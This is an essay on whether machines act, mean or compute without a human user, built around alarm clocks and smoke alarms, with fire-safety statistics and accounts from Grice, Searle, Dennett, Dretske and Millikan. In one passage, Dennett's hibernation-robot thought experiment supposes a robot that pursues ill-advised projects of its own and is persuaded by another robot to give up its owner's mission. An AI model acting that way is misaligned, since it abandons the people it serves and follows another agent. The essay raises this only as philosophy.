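# Whether machines can act or reason without a human user: the example of an alarm

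## What an alarm does, and which people it depends on

An alarm is a device that gives a signal, usually a sound, at a chosen time or when it detects a condition such as smoke. It rings with nobody touching it, so it seems to act alone. Yet people build it, set it and respond to it, and without them the ring seems to matter to no one. Factory controllers, driverless cars and AI agents (language models that software runs in a loop so that they can take actions and see the results) raise the same puzzle. An alarm has so few parts that we can examine each one and ask how it involves a person.

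### Hammer, alarm and thermostat

A *tool* is a thing through which a person carries out their own action. A hammer, the plainest example, drives a nail only while someone swings it. The *user* of a device is whoever puts it to a purpose, and a hammer's user has to be there for every blow. The *designer* is whoever decided what the device does and what it is for, and a hammer's designer may have died long ago.

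An alarm clock has a user too, even while that person is asleep. The word "user" here covers anyone who puts a device to a purpose, whether or not they are present while it runs. An *intervention* is a human act, after the device has started, that changes or completes what it does. An alarm clock needs no intervention between bedtime and the ring. A device that runs for some time without intervention has *operational autonomy*, which even a wound spring has. In the older philosophical sense, autonomy is *self-governance*, which means setting or revising one's own aims or rules. Standards, laws and philosophers differ on which sense the word should carry.

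An alarm makes a noise and relies on whoever hears it to act, whereas a thermostat changes the temperature it measures. It switches the heating on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when the room has warmed. This is why thermostats come up in disputes about *agents*. An agent selects actions for their effects on some goal, and writers dispute what more is required to be one. It is not clear that a thermostat selects anything, and a person chose the temperature it maintains.

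Another role is the *operator*, a person who watches a running device and can respond to it or step in. A power station has operators, but a bedside clock usually has none.

### From a change of state to a person getting up

A wind-up alarm clock stores energy in a spring. A balance wheel swings back and forth, and each swing lets the gears move forward by a small fixed amount. An electronic clock counts pulses instead. Both clocks have a state that changes steadily. The night before the alarm, the user sets a second value to compare with that state, either the position of a small extra hand or four digits in memory. When the state matches the set value, a catch releases a striker in the wind-up clock, or a circuit closes in the electronic clock and current reaches a buzzer.

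A smoke alarm has a sensor where the clock has a timer. In a photoelectric alarm, a lamp shines into a dark chamber, aimed away from a light sensor. Smoke entering the chamber scatters some of the light onto the sensor. An ionization alarm contains a speck of americium-241, a radioactive metal, which charges the air in two chambers so that a faint current flows through each. One chamber is open to the room and the other keeps smoke out. Smoke particles entering the open chamber take up some of the charged molecules, which reduces the current there, and the circuit detects the difference between the two chambers. In both designs, electronics switch on the horn when the reading passes a threshold.

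| Step | Alarm clock | Smoke alarm | Who it depends on | Must they be present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state changes | The count of time advances | Smoke alters the light or current in a chamber | Designer; maintainer, who winds the spring or replaces the battery | No |
| The device compares the state with a set value | Current time against the hour chosen | Reading against a threshold | Setter for the clock; designer for the smoke alarm | No |
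| A circuit closes | Power reaches the buzzer | Power reaches the horn | Designer and maintainer | No |
| The device makes a sound | Ring | Loud tone | Designer; for a smoke alarm, also whoever chose where to put it | No |
| Someone responds | The sleeper gets up | Occupants leave, fight the fire or call for help | Listener, or an operator if there is one | Yes, in earshot or at the far end of a line |

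The person who sets an alarm and the person who hears it are both users. With an alarm clock, they are normally the same person a few hours apart. With a smoke alarm, different people do these jobs, and they may never meet.

An alarm depends on its designers more than it appears to, because someone had to decide whether it would go off at burnt toast. In the United States, part of that decision lies with the committees behind UL 217, a product standard for smoke alarms, and their votes can affect how alarms behave years later. Ahrens (2019), in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a report for the National Fire Protection Association, describes a new requirement that alarms resist cooking fumes and still sound within three minutes when polyurethane foam burns. Ahrens expected this to bind manufacturers from 2020. But according to *Fire Prevention*, published by the firefighters' union IAFF,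 the new edition of the standard passed in 2015 and took effect only in January 2023, after two extensions. In late 2022 the committee for NFPA 72, the national fire alarm code, voted to allow the use of older alarms until January 2025.

A smoke alarm's owner does not normally choose its threshold. The person who installs it comes closest to setting it, by choosing its position, which matters a lot. *Detailed analysis of fires and response times to fires* (2026), from England's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), reports why alarms stayed silent in house fires. Smoke or heat never reached the detector in 49% of such cases, and in another 17% the fire was in an area that the system did not cover. Some of those fires were presumably just small or far away, so bad placement does not explain all of the 66%.

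People often forget that an alarm depends on someone to maintain it. In American home fires from 2012 to 2016 that were large enough to set off an alarm, Ahrens attributes 43% of the failures to a missing or disconnected battery and another 25% to a dead one. Ahrens also reports that when the Dallas fire department went back to homes where it had installed alarms with long-life batteries, 84% of the alarms installed two years earlier were working, compared with 22% of those installed ten years earlier. The maintainer need not be in the house when the alarm sounds, but the device runs "by itself" for years only if somebody keeps coming back to check it. Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) reports that 61% of US households test their alarms less often than recommended.

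The listener is the only person in the table who has to be there. Electrical Safety First's *Experts sound the alarm over Brits’ poor smoke alarm-testing habits* (2026) describes a fire, reportedly from an e-bike battery, that set off the alarms in a Derbyshire home in the middle of the night. The alarms gave the family time to get out through a first-floor window. Gilbert, Cleary and colleagues (2021), in *Response Time Impact of Smoke Alarms*, estimate that alarms shorten the gap between ignition and the call to the fire department by 19.2 minutes on average. They inferred this by comparing how often fires had spread beyond the first room, with and without alarms, and calculating how many minutes of extra fire-engine travel would make the same difference. The figure covers only reported fires, and they suspect that the method understates the reduction.

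Those minutes help only if someone hears the alarm and realises what it means. The sound may be too quiet to wake anyone by the time it reaches them. Ahrens cites measurements in which a closed lightweight door reduced the signal by 10 to 20 decibels and each storey reduced it by about 20 more. People who do hear the alarm may still not realise there is a fire. Gilbert and colleagues summarise interviews with ten people in Kent who had been injured in accidental house fires. Half had not realised there was a fire even after hearing an alarm or seeing smoke. The sample is very small and includes only people who were injured, but their mistake is understandable, because alarms usually sound when there is no fire. In a 2010 American poll that Ahrens reports, 63% of people whose alarm had sounded in the past year attributed the latest occasion to ordinary cooking, smoking or steam, and 5% said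 that it had alerted them to a real fire.

In some buildings, the person who receives the alarm is an operator somewhere else. Large systems send the signal to a control panel, and Ahrens notes that the fire department often responds when a monitored system goes off, even if the occupants have already dealt with the fire.

### The dependence argument

If half of those ten people could be near an alarm or in sight of smoke without taking in that the house was on fire, then the sound does not carry its meaning to the hearer the way that heat carries to a hand. From that thought one can build a general argument about machines:

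1. An alarm's ring is only a sound unless someone takes it as a signal.
2. The same holds of every device's output. A figure on a screen or the movement of a valve is only a physical event unless someone takes it to mean something or puts it to use.
3. Acting and reasoning are more than producing physical events: the output has to mean something or serve an aim.
4. So no machine acts or reasons without a user.

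Line 4 does not follow without line 3, which is easy to leave unsaid. In line 1, the ring has what philosophers call derived intentionality, which means it is about something only because people design, use or interpret it that way. The argument depends most on line 2, which generalizes from a device whose whole job is to get somebody's attention to devices in general. The thermostat is an awkward case for line 2, since the room gets warmer whether or not anyone takes the click of the switch as a signal. A defender can reply that warming a room is *heating a home* only because people want it warm.

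The word "someone" is also ambiguous. If it refers only to the listener, a ring that nobody hears is just noise. But the designer meant the ring as a warning years ago, and so did the owner who bought the alarm. If their intention is enough, the ring is a signal even when nobody hears it, and line 4 means only that every machine has had a user or a designer at some time.

Andrew Basden comes close to that milder version on dooy.info, his website about the philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd. Basden asks whether a computer that runs for a long time without intervention should count as something "in itself", apart from people, and gives four reasons for doubt. First, people wrote the program, or wrote an earlier program that led to it. Second, running it has a point only as part of some human purpose, such as controlling a car engine. Third, people monitor it in many cases, and his simplest example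 is a whistle that blows when something goes wrong, which is an alarm. Fourth, people are responsible for what happens during the run. Only the third reason requires a person to be present during the run, and Basden claims it for many cases of automation, not all.

Basden also concedes that once a program is in memory, physical laws carry it forward, so computers can run "by themselves" reliably for a time. In Dooyeweerd's vocabulary, the computer is a "subject" in the physical aspect of reality, meaning that it behaves under physical law in its own right. Meaning and responsibility come in only through people. Basden therefore accepts that a clock can tick all night by itself. He claims that a description of the clock that leaves people out is incomplete, which is a much weaker claim than line 4.

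The essay *Automation and transaction technologies* describes automation as a way for a person to act at a place and time where they are not physically present. The person triggers a series of predefined events, which then run. On this description, sleepers who set the clock for seven wake themselves, eight hours after setting it, and the clock is a tool just as the hammer is. The essay adds that it is often very unclear who can interfere once the series has begun.

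### An alarm in an empty house

Against all this stands a plain observation. Smoke fills a kitchen while the family is away, and the alarm goes off anyway.

In its statistics on house fires in England, MHCLG distinguishes between a smoke alarm *operating* and a smoke alarm *raising the alarm*. Fire services attended 26,180 dwelling fires in the year to March 2026. An alarm operated and raised the alarm in 48% of them, operated without raising the alarm in 10%, and did not operate in 19%. The other 23% were in homes with no alarm. One of the reasons listed for an alarm operating without raising the alarm is "no person in earshot".

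That reason covers a minority of the 10%. In the English figures for 2013 to 2018 that Ahrens quotes, somebody had already raised the alarm before the device sounded in about 60% of such fires. Nobody was within hearing distance in 19–20%, and in 13% the occupants did not respond. If the one-in-five share still holds, alarms now sound with nobody in earshot at roughly 500 English house fires a year. (Not every one of those houses need have been empty. A person at the bottom of a long garden is out of earshot too.)

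The ministry describes the alarms in the 48% as having functioned as intended, so its idea of a working alarm includes a person who receives the message. Supporters of the dependence argument can cite this description, while opponents can cite the other column, where the same officials record that the device operated with nobody there to hear it.

The example of the empty house also weakens line 4 less than it first appears to. The family is away but is still the alarm's user, because they put it there for a purpose. The example refutes only the claim that a machine does nothing without a user *present*.

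### Three questions that the dispute runs together

The two sides are partly answering different questions. There are at least three: whether the device operates without intervention, whether its output means anything without people, and whether it reasons or has aims of its own. The empty-house example concerns the first. The dependence argument starts with meaning, in line 1, and ends with acting and reasoning, in line 4. This shift is easier to miss because "act" has two senses. In one sense, an alarm acts when smoke reaches it, just as acid acts on metal. In the other, only a thing with an aim acts, and hardly anyone would say that a smoke alarm wants the family to survive.

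Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A painted sign that reads DANGER means something to those who can read it, but it does not operate. A stream can turn the wheel of an abandoned mill for years without intervention, though no one thinks the turning means anything. A thermostat holds a room to a target temperature without intervention, but it is debatable whether that target belongs in any sense to the thermostat or only to the person who set it.

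The questions also call for different evidence. Fire services can count how often alarms sounded with nobody in earshot, and maintenance crews can test how many still work after ten years. No amount of this data would show whether the sound in the empty kitchen was a warning or only a noise.

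## The argument that an alarm's ring means nothing without people

Whether the ring in that empty kitchen was a warning depends partly on the sense of "means". Smoke means fire in one sense, and three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full in another. An alarm's ring has meaning in both senses, but only the second requires people.

### Smoke, bus bells and two senses of "means"

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called the two senses natural and non-natural. Smoke over a hill is the example of natural meaning in the lecture notes *Gricean Pragmatism*; Grice's own was a patient's spots, which mean measles. Nobody can consistently say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. Yet it makes perfect sense to say that three rings mean the bus is full, and that the conductor has rung them by mistake. Grice gave five tests of this sort. Here they are, applied to a photoelectric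 smoke alarm:

| Grice's test | "The ring means that something has scattered light in the chamber" | "The ring means that there is a fire" |
|---|---|---|
| Can one add "but it isn't so"? | No. If a wiring fault set off the horn, the ring never meant that | Yes. It was only toast |
| Can one go on to talk of "what is meant by" the ring? | No | Yes |
| Does it follow that somebody meant something by it, or should have? | No | Yes, the designer and perhaps the owner |
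| Can a phrase in quotation marks follow "means"? | No | Yes: "Fire!" |
| Does "The fact that it is ringing means that..." say roughly the same? | Yes | No |

The middle column is natural meaning, which does not depend on anyone being there to hear the ring. If smoke reaches the sensor while the family is on holiday, the ring means scattered light in the way that spots mean measles, and it would still mean this if everyone who had ever known about the alarm were dead. Line 1 of the dependence argument, that a ring is only a sound unless someone takes it as a signal, is therefore false of natural meaning. It could still be true of the kind of meaning in the right-hand column, where a ring can be a false alarm.

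Grice held, roughly, that a person means something non-naturally by an utterance if they intend it to produce an effect in an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. He counted gestures and pictures as utterances. Suppose someone wants to persuade a husband that another man is too familiar with his wife. Showing him a photograph doesn't count as meaning something non-naturally, because the photograph would persuade him even if he came across it by accident. Showing him a drawing does count, because it persuades him only if he realises that somebody is trying to tell him something and isn't just doodling.

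On Grice's account, waking the sleeper is not part of what an alarm clock's ring means. The clock wakes people by being loud, and it would wake a guest who had never seen one before. Grice excluded effects like this because he thought the audience must have a reason to respond, not merely a cause. He imagined someone who blushes on recognising a certain grunt as a request to blush, and denied that the grunt means anything. If the ring means anything, it means that it is seven o'clock and time to get up. The sleeper grasps this by recognising their own intention from the night before.

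A smoke alarm falls somewhere between the photograph and the drawing. A fire engineer who hears one can infer smoke from knowing how the sensor works, without considering anyone's intentions. Most people know little about the sensor and leave the house because they assume that somebody installed the alarm to warn them.

When an alarm sounds automatically, nobody decides to sound it at that moment, which is a problem for an account that bases meaning on intentions. Grice met the same difficulty with traffic lights. He was inclined to say that a change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town corporation, meant this by that particular change. He settled for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". With an alarm, the intentions can be those of a designer who decided years ago that every such ring should warn whoever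 was in earshot. Grice's formula also concerns what a person intends, whether or not they succeed, so a ring that nobody hears can still be a warning, just as a letter lost in the post still means what its writer meant.

### Derived and original intentionality

Philosophers use *intentionality* for the property of being about something. (It has no special connection with doing things on purpose.) A fear of snakes is about snakes, and a fire warning is about a fire. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, a study of the philosopher John Searle, sets out three sentences with which Searle separates real aboutness from its imitations and borrowings:

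- "I am now thirsty" describes a state that is about water in its own right. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, and other writers call it *original* intentionality.
- "My lawn is thirsty" is a metaphor. The lawn has no desires, and Searle calls this as-if intentionality, which for him is no intentionality at all.
- "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty'" is literally true, but the French words have this meaning only because French speakers give it to them. Their intentionality is derived.

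Like the French words, an alarm's ring has derived intentionality, which means that its meaning comes from people. Saying that a smoke alarm "hates bacon" is a figure of speech, like saying that a lawn is thirsty.

Daniel Dennett rejects original intentionality, but he set out the case for it sympathetically, starting from a discussion by John Haugeland. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it for people to use. If the whole text were put into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think they were talking to someone. The computer would still be a tool, and its answers would be about things only because of how people use it. Even a chess computer has the goal of beating its opponent only because someone gave it that goal. Dennett found this line of thought persuasive but did not think it was really an argument.

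Fred Dretske came closer to giving one in *Machines and the mental* (1985). He held that computers lack something essential to rational agents, because they manipulate symbols without access to what the symbols stand for. If a symbol has its meaning only through people's purposes in communicating, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does with the symbol. For example, if a family agreed to treat a smoke alarm's horn as a dinner bell, and the cook held a smoking match under the alarm when the food was ready, every current in the circuit would be the same as before. Fire helps explain why someone fixed the alarm to the ceiling, but not why the horn sounded when light reached the sensor.

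Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, argued that symbols are information in the true sense only if they have some relevance for the thing that manipulates them. Nothing that happens in a house has any relevance for its smoke alarm, not even a fire that sets it ringing and is about to destroy it.

### A vending machine in Panama and an alarm in the kitchen

Dennett examined these claims using a drinks machine, a device hardly more complicated than an alarm. The machine, located in the United States, has a part designed to accept quarters and reject other objects. When someone inserts a quarter, this part enters an internal state that Dennett calls Q, which "means" that a genuine US quarter has arrived. Certain metal slugs also put the machine into Q. People call those cases mistakes, but nothing in the mechanism marks them as mistakes, since physics explains why a slug triggers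 Q just as well as it explains why a quarter does. The part detects quarters, rather than quarters or slugs, only because its designers, builders, owners and users want it to.

Now somebody ships the machine to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and a coin dealer told Dennett that standard vending machines could not distinguish the two. If a Panamanian drinks company has chosen the machine to take quarter-balboas, the state that used to be Q is correct when a quarter-balboa goes in and mistaken when a US quarter does. This is the reverse of what was correct in the United States, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

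Dennett added that it matters how the machine got there. If the company picked it for this job, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa counts as correct. If it reached Panama by mistake, that first acceptance means nothing, although somebody may soon notice that the machine is useful and give it the job. On this view, someone's past choice can settle what a machine's state means today, even if that person is absent.

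Moving a smoke alarm within one house can similarly change which rings count as errors. In the hallway, a ring caused by burnt toast is a false alarm. Suppose that the owner has lost their sense of smell and moves the alarm to a shelf above the toaster to detect burning toast. The smoke, the threshold and the horn are the same, but a ring caused by burnt toast is now a success. A ring caused by a smouldering tea towel is now, strictly speaking, an error, even though the owner would welcome the warning.

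The kitchen case is less clear than the Panama case. The owner presumably still wants to know about fires, so the alarm may have two jobs, and the ring over the tea towel is then correct for one and mistaken for the other. A guest who doesn't know about the arrangement will hear a fire alarm and leave the house. The guest is wrong about what the ring means by the owner's purpose, but right by the manufacturer's. Dennett's view implies that once we know who wanted what from the alarm, there is nothing more to find out about what the ring means.

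An owner also cannot give an alarm any job they like. The newer alarms that the UL 217 committees required to resist cooking fumes would detect toast poorly whatever the owner decided. *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange about Searle's book of the same name, quotes Searle describing how people collectively impose functions on things that could not otherwise perform them. Money has this kind of function, since a banknote buys nothing unless people accept it, but an alarm on the toaster shelf responds to toast because of its sensor.

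The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the vending machine irrelevant when Dennett first proposed discussing it, because such devices obviously have only derived intentionality. He seems right about such devices. No amount of examining the alarm's circuit will show whether it is a fire detector or a toast detector. But this shows only that people must help give the alarm its meaning at some point, not that someone must be there when the horn sounds.

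### What a ring indicates and what it is for

Dretske thought that some meaning needs no interpreter, and he used a doorbell as his example. While the circuit is sound, a ring indicates that somebody is pressing the button. When a short circuit rings the bell, the ring does not indicate that anyone is at the door, whatever the designer intended. Indication in this sense is close to Grice's natural meaning and has the same limitation, that it can never be false. A ring can be a false alarm only if it has the function of indicating fire and fails to do so.

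People give doorbells and alarms the function of indicating something. Dretske wanted to find functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes, and he proposed that organisms acquire them through learning. On his account, an animal repeatedly exposed to something develops an internal state whose function is to indicate that thing.

In correspondence with Dennett, Dretske allowed that people could in principle build an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the moment it was made. An alarm that learned which kinds of smoke are harmless by adjusting its threshold whenever someone pressed the hush button would have a weak claim to it, because the household would be teaching the alarm and success would still be whatever suited the household. A machine would have a better claim if its mistakes had consequences for the machine itself.

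Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a moment when learning ends and the meaning becomes fixed. A wrong response counts as an error only after that moment, because until then it is part of acquiring the meaning. Any choice of moment seems arbitrary. Dennett objected that if trial and error during one animal's life can produce a natural function, trial and error over the history of a species should be able to do the same, so inborn states would have natural functions too.

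Ruth Millikan's theory relies on that longer history. She calls what a thing is for its *proper function*, which is roughly the effect for which nature or people selected earlier things of the same kind. Her paper *In Defense of Proper Functions* argues that definitions of function that ignore history work badly for things that cannot do their job. An alarm with a dead battery cannot detect smoke, but it is still a smoke alarm. Likewise, the family's absence does not change why somebody made or bought the alarm, so it still has its function, and its ring can be correct or mistaken with nobody there.

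For an artefact, though, the history that Millikan relies on consists mostly of people's choices. Her account does not require a present user, but it still depends on the people who made those earlier choices.

Searle would not accept even this much independence. As *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* explains, he holds that people assign all functions, including biological ones. This makes every function *observer-relative*, meaning that a thing has it only in relation to people who use or regard the thing in a certain way. A heart would pump blood even if there were nobody to think about hearts, but on Searle's view it is *for* pumping blood only because we value life and survival. One possible reply is that "for" leaves a goal unstated. Once someone specifies the goal, such as keeping the animal alive, whether pumping contributes to it is a matter of fact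 that does not depend on anyone valuing the animal.

The claim is also open to question for artefacts, where it seems strongest. *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* calls Searle's idea that being a screwdriver is observer-relative "either false or trivial". It describes two ways in which people put intentionality into an artefact. They deliberately give it its shape and other physical properties, and they intend the process by which it does what they designed it to do. In an alarm, people made the slots to let smoke in and intended the process that sounds the horn. These facts about what people did and intended do not change when a visitor mistakes the alarm for a doorbell.

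All these accounts appeal to a history of learning, selection or design. Dilworth (2006), in *A reflexive dispositional analysis of mechanistic perception*, points out that if perception requires an evolutionary history, machines without one cannot perceive anything. On his own account, which requires no history, a thing perceives an item if that item acts on one of its sensors and thereby causes it to acquire a disposition towards the same item. A gallery security system perceives an intruder if it detects him and then traps him behind steel shutters until the police arrive, but a camera that only records him perceives nothing. The security system's state is about the intruder because he triggered it and the system acts on him.

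By that standard, a plain smoke alarm probably perceives nothing, since it does nothing to the fire. It extends the perception of whoever hears it, as the camera does for a guard who watches the recording. Dilworth's account therefore supports line 1 of the dependence argument, which is about alarms, but not line 2, which makes the same claim about the output of every device. However, his standard is very easy to meet. A thermostat would seem to meet it, because a cold room causes it to warm the room. Searle could say that the shutters and the thermostat have only the intentionality of the thirsty lawn.

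### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett doubts that people have a special kind of meaning that alarms lack. His account starts from how we predict what things will do. We can predict from a thing's parts and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from what somebody designed it to do, which he calls the design stance. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, recalls Dennett's standard example of an alarm clock in a motel. A traveller sets the clock and it wakes them, though they have never wondered how it works.

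From the *intentional stance*, we treat a thing as having beliefs and goals and predict that it will act rationally given them. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict in this way. A thing qualifies as an intentional system if treating it as rational is a useful way to predict its behaviour. As *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) emphasises, we are not supposed to settle first whether it *really* has beliefs.

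The intentional stance, which treats an alarm clock as believing that it is seven and wanting its owner up, adds nothing to what we can predict more simply from the design stance. Dennett therefore imagined a machine for which the simpler methods would fail.

Suppose someone wants to experience the twenty-fifth century and plans to hibernate in a capsule that will wake them in 2401. So far the capsule is an alarm clock set more than four hundred years ahead. But it needs energy and protection until then, and the owner can't count on distant descendants to provide them. A capsule fixed in one place would be vulnerable, because somebody might build a road through the site. The owner therefore builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find fuel and avoid danger.

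The owner will be unconscious throughout, so the robot has to make its own plans. It may meet other robots protecting their own sleepers, and it has to decide whether to compete with them for supplies or form an alliance. It will derive secondary goals from its ultimate goal of preserving its owner, and these may lead it into projects that last a century. Some of these projects may be ill-advised, however carefully the owner designed the robot. Another robot may convince it to give up its own mission and serve that robot's instead.

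According to believers in original intentionality, the robot's deciding and planning are only as-if, and whatever meaning they have comes from the owner's purpose. Dennett then compared the robot with people, using Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes. People's interests can differ from those of their genes, as the robot's projects can differ from its owner's. Dennett inferred that if the robot has only derived intentionality because something else's needs explain why it exists, the same is true of people.

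One obvious objection is that the robot had engineers who knew what they wanted, whereas genes know nothing. Dennett agreed that genes are not designers. He argued that the designing is done by natural selection, a slow process that has no foresight and represents nothing. Even so, some effects of a trait explain why it spread, while others only came along with it. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of the rhythm of their beating. Dennett thinks this is enough to give hearts a function, and that our thoughts get their content in the same way. On his view, a shopping list in someone's head is no more intrinsically about milk than a list on paper. He also welcomed the mindlessness of natural selection, because if all meaning had to come from an earlier mind that already meant something, the series would never end.

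An unwelcome consequence, which Dennett accepts, is that a signal may have no single correct meaning. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Either the signal from its eye means "fly" and is mistaken, or it means "small dark moving patch" and is accurate. Natural selection doesn't settle which, and Dennett holds that when two interpretations work equally well, no further fact decides between them. He says the same about human thoughts. Many philosophers find this incredible. Saul Kripke, setting out a reply on Wittgenstein's behalf with which he had some sympathy, called it bizarre to suppose that we lack direct access to what we mean by "plus".

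Searle replied to Dennett that without a distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, everything becomes mental. In a passage that Jafarov quotes, he points out that everything in the universe obeys laws of nature and so behaves with some regularity, as if it were following rules and acting on desires. Jafarov considers this unfair, because Dennett had foreseen the problem and drawn a distinction between intentional systems to meet it. The demand that the intentional stance be *useful* also helps answer Searle's objection. Anyone can predict a stone's fall from physics, and adding that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't improve the prediction.

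Searle's view of functions answers the inference from natural selection more directly. If a heart has a function only relative to observers, then natural selection did not give it one, and did not give thoughts their meaning either. Searle argues that functions depend on intentionality, which he takes to be a basic feature of the world, and that creatures that have it assign functions to everything else. He regards mental states as biological phenomena, as real as digestion. Evolution may explain how brains that produce such states came to exist, but the states are about things in their own right.

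Much of this disagreement depends on what "derived" means. A thing can be produced by a process without getting its meaning from that process. Digestion isn't made second-hand by the fact that stomachs evolved, and Searle can reasonably say the same about thought. But then the robot's planning isn't second-hand merely because engineers built the robot. Searle needs some further difference between brains and robots, and he offers one. He ties the mind to consciousness and to the biology of the brain, and he denies that computation alone could produce original intentionality. He may be right, but this is a claim about what goes on inside the robot, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the owner is awake and giving orders.

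### A user now, a user once, or only a designer

Removing people one at a time is one way to find out how many an alarm needs for its ring to be a warning.

Grice's formula, Dennett's treatment of the vending machine and Millikan's proper functions all allow a ring in an empty house to be a warning. Someone who denies this must hold that a ring means something only if it reaches a listener. Whether the ring was a warning would then depend on whether a neighbour happened to have a window open. It seems more natural to say that the ring was a warning nobody received.

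Next, suppose the owner has died and the house is empty until someone buys it. The alarm's long-life battery still works. The alarm has no living user, but its purpose hasn't changed, so having had a user in the past seems to be enough to give it that purpose.

An alarm's ring may be a warning even if nobody chose the alarm to protect the building. A factory might ship an alarm with its battery connected, and it might still be in its box at the back of a warehouse, without the manager knowing it is there, when some cardboard starts to smoulder. Dennett's vending machine, sent to Panama by accident, is a similar case, but it received coins that its designers had never considered, while the alarm is responding to exactly the sort of thing it was designed to detect. Its ring is surely a warning, and if so, a designer is enough to make it one.

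The theories give different answers when an alarm has no designer. Suppose that scrap metal and old electronics in a junkyard fall together by chance into a working smoke alarm. When smoke gets in and the horn sounds, the ring has natural meaning. On Millikan's account it has no other meaning, because a thing with no history has no proper function, and nothing it did could count as a false alarm. Dennett gave origins less weight. He pointed out that someone who tries to make a pocket watch may end up with a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and he thought that what a thing does well is often a better guide to its function than what its maker said. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish two versions of his design stance for artefacts, only one of which requires us to describe a designing agent as having beliefs and goals. On the other version, the junkyard's owner could perhaps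 treat the thing as a smoke alarm purely because of what it does. But if the owner then hangs it in the office to detect fires, they have become its user and given it a job.

Line 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form, in which a ring is a warning, and not just an effect of smoke, only if somebody at some time made or chose the alarm for that purpose. If the same is true of other devices, line 4 holds only in its milder reading, that every machine has had a user or a designer at some time. The robot with its sleeping owner meets that condition too, so the conclusion no longer rules out any machine that people have built on purpose. To reach a stronger conclusion, a defender would have to change line 3 to require, as Dretske did, that the output have some relevance for the machine itself. An alarm clearly fails that test, whether or not people are present.

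## Whether a machine calculates or reasons when nobody uses the result

An alarm's ring warns of fire only because somebody made or chose the alarm for that purpose. Arithmetic seems to depend less on people, since seven and five make twelve whether or not anyone is counting. A computer that adds a column of figures in an empty office therefore appears to get the right answer without help. If it does, line 2 of the dependence argument is false of that computer, because its output is more than a physical event before anybody reads it.

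Searle, who separated intrinsic from derived intentionality, denied that a computer adds numbers in its own right. He thought that without people to interpret it, the computer is only a circuit changing state.

### Searle's argument that nothing is a computer by itself

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, was arguing about brains, but his reasoning covers any machine:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols. Searle took this from Alan Turing, whose abstract computer writes and rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape.
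2. No physical feature makes something a 0 or a 1. Anyone who opens a computer will find voltages, and other machines could use cogs or water pipes instead.
3. A physical state is therefore a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one.
4. A machine therefore computes only relative to someone who interprets its states as symbols.

Most of the argument depends on step 2, which Searle supported by contrasting computers with thermostats. A thermostat can be made from various materials, but it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer needs states that somebody could count as 0s and 1s, and one writer Searle quotes thought that trained pigeons could serve as one. An alarm is like the thermostat, since it has to make a noise. Searle can therefore agree that an alarm sounds by itself and still deny that the chip inside it calculates.

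Searle had already argued, with his Chinese Room, that computing isn't enough for understanding. A person who knows no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. In 1990 he also denied that a computer follows rules at all. A person doing long division follows rules consciously, and this explains what they write down. Engineers build a computer to behave as if it were following the same rules, but voltages make it work. New Savanna (2017), a blog, quotes Searle making the same contrast between his pocket calculator's adding of 2 and 2 and his own, which he calls "intrinsic, original, and real". The blogger calls this a semantic quibble, because it doesn't tell us whether circuits like the calculator's could make up an intelligence.

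Searle also said that, on the textbook definition of computing, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. He thought a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he did not think any definition could remove computing's dependence on an observer.

### One circuit that computes AND or OR

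Suppose a warehouse manager installs an alarm with two smoke sensors to reduce false alarms. Each sensor puts a high voltage on its wire when it detects smoke, and the siren sounds only when both voltages are high. In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst discusses this kind of circuit, which he takes from the philosopher Mark Sprevak.

| Sensor A | Sensor B | Wire to siren | Siren | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
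|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Silent | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low | High | Low | Silent | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High | Low | Low | Silent | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High | High | High | Sounds | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If we read high as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit computes AND. If we read high as 0, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Nothing in the circuit favours either reading. The first four columns are the same on both readings, and the siren sounds on the same occasions.

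The two readings describe the same alarm behavior, so anyone who knows one can work out the other. On the AND reading, the siren sounds if sensors A and B have both detected smoke. On the OR reading, it stays silent if the air is clear at A or at B.

The circuit also rules out many readings. Even if we choose the labels separately for each of the three wires, we can reach only eight of the sixteen possible functions from two binary inputs to one binary output. No labelling makes the circuit compute "exactly one of the two", because that function gives each output in two rows out of four, while this circuit gives one output in three rows and the other in one. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle's side of the dispute but concede that fewer readings fit as circuits become more complex. They insist that some choice of labels always remains.

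### Who has to do the labelling, and when

Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, argues that Searle's terms are misleading when they describe a machine as computing only relative to an observer. Whether a circuit computes depends mainly on somebody, usually the designer, having once assigned 0 and 1 to its voltages. Hardly anything depends on whether someone is watching the circuit or on what anyone now thinks about it. On this account, the warehouse alarm doesn't stop computing when the manager goes home.

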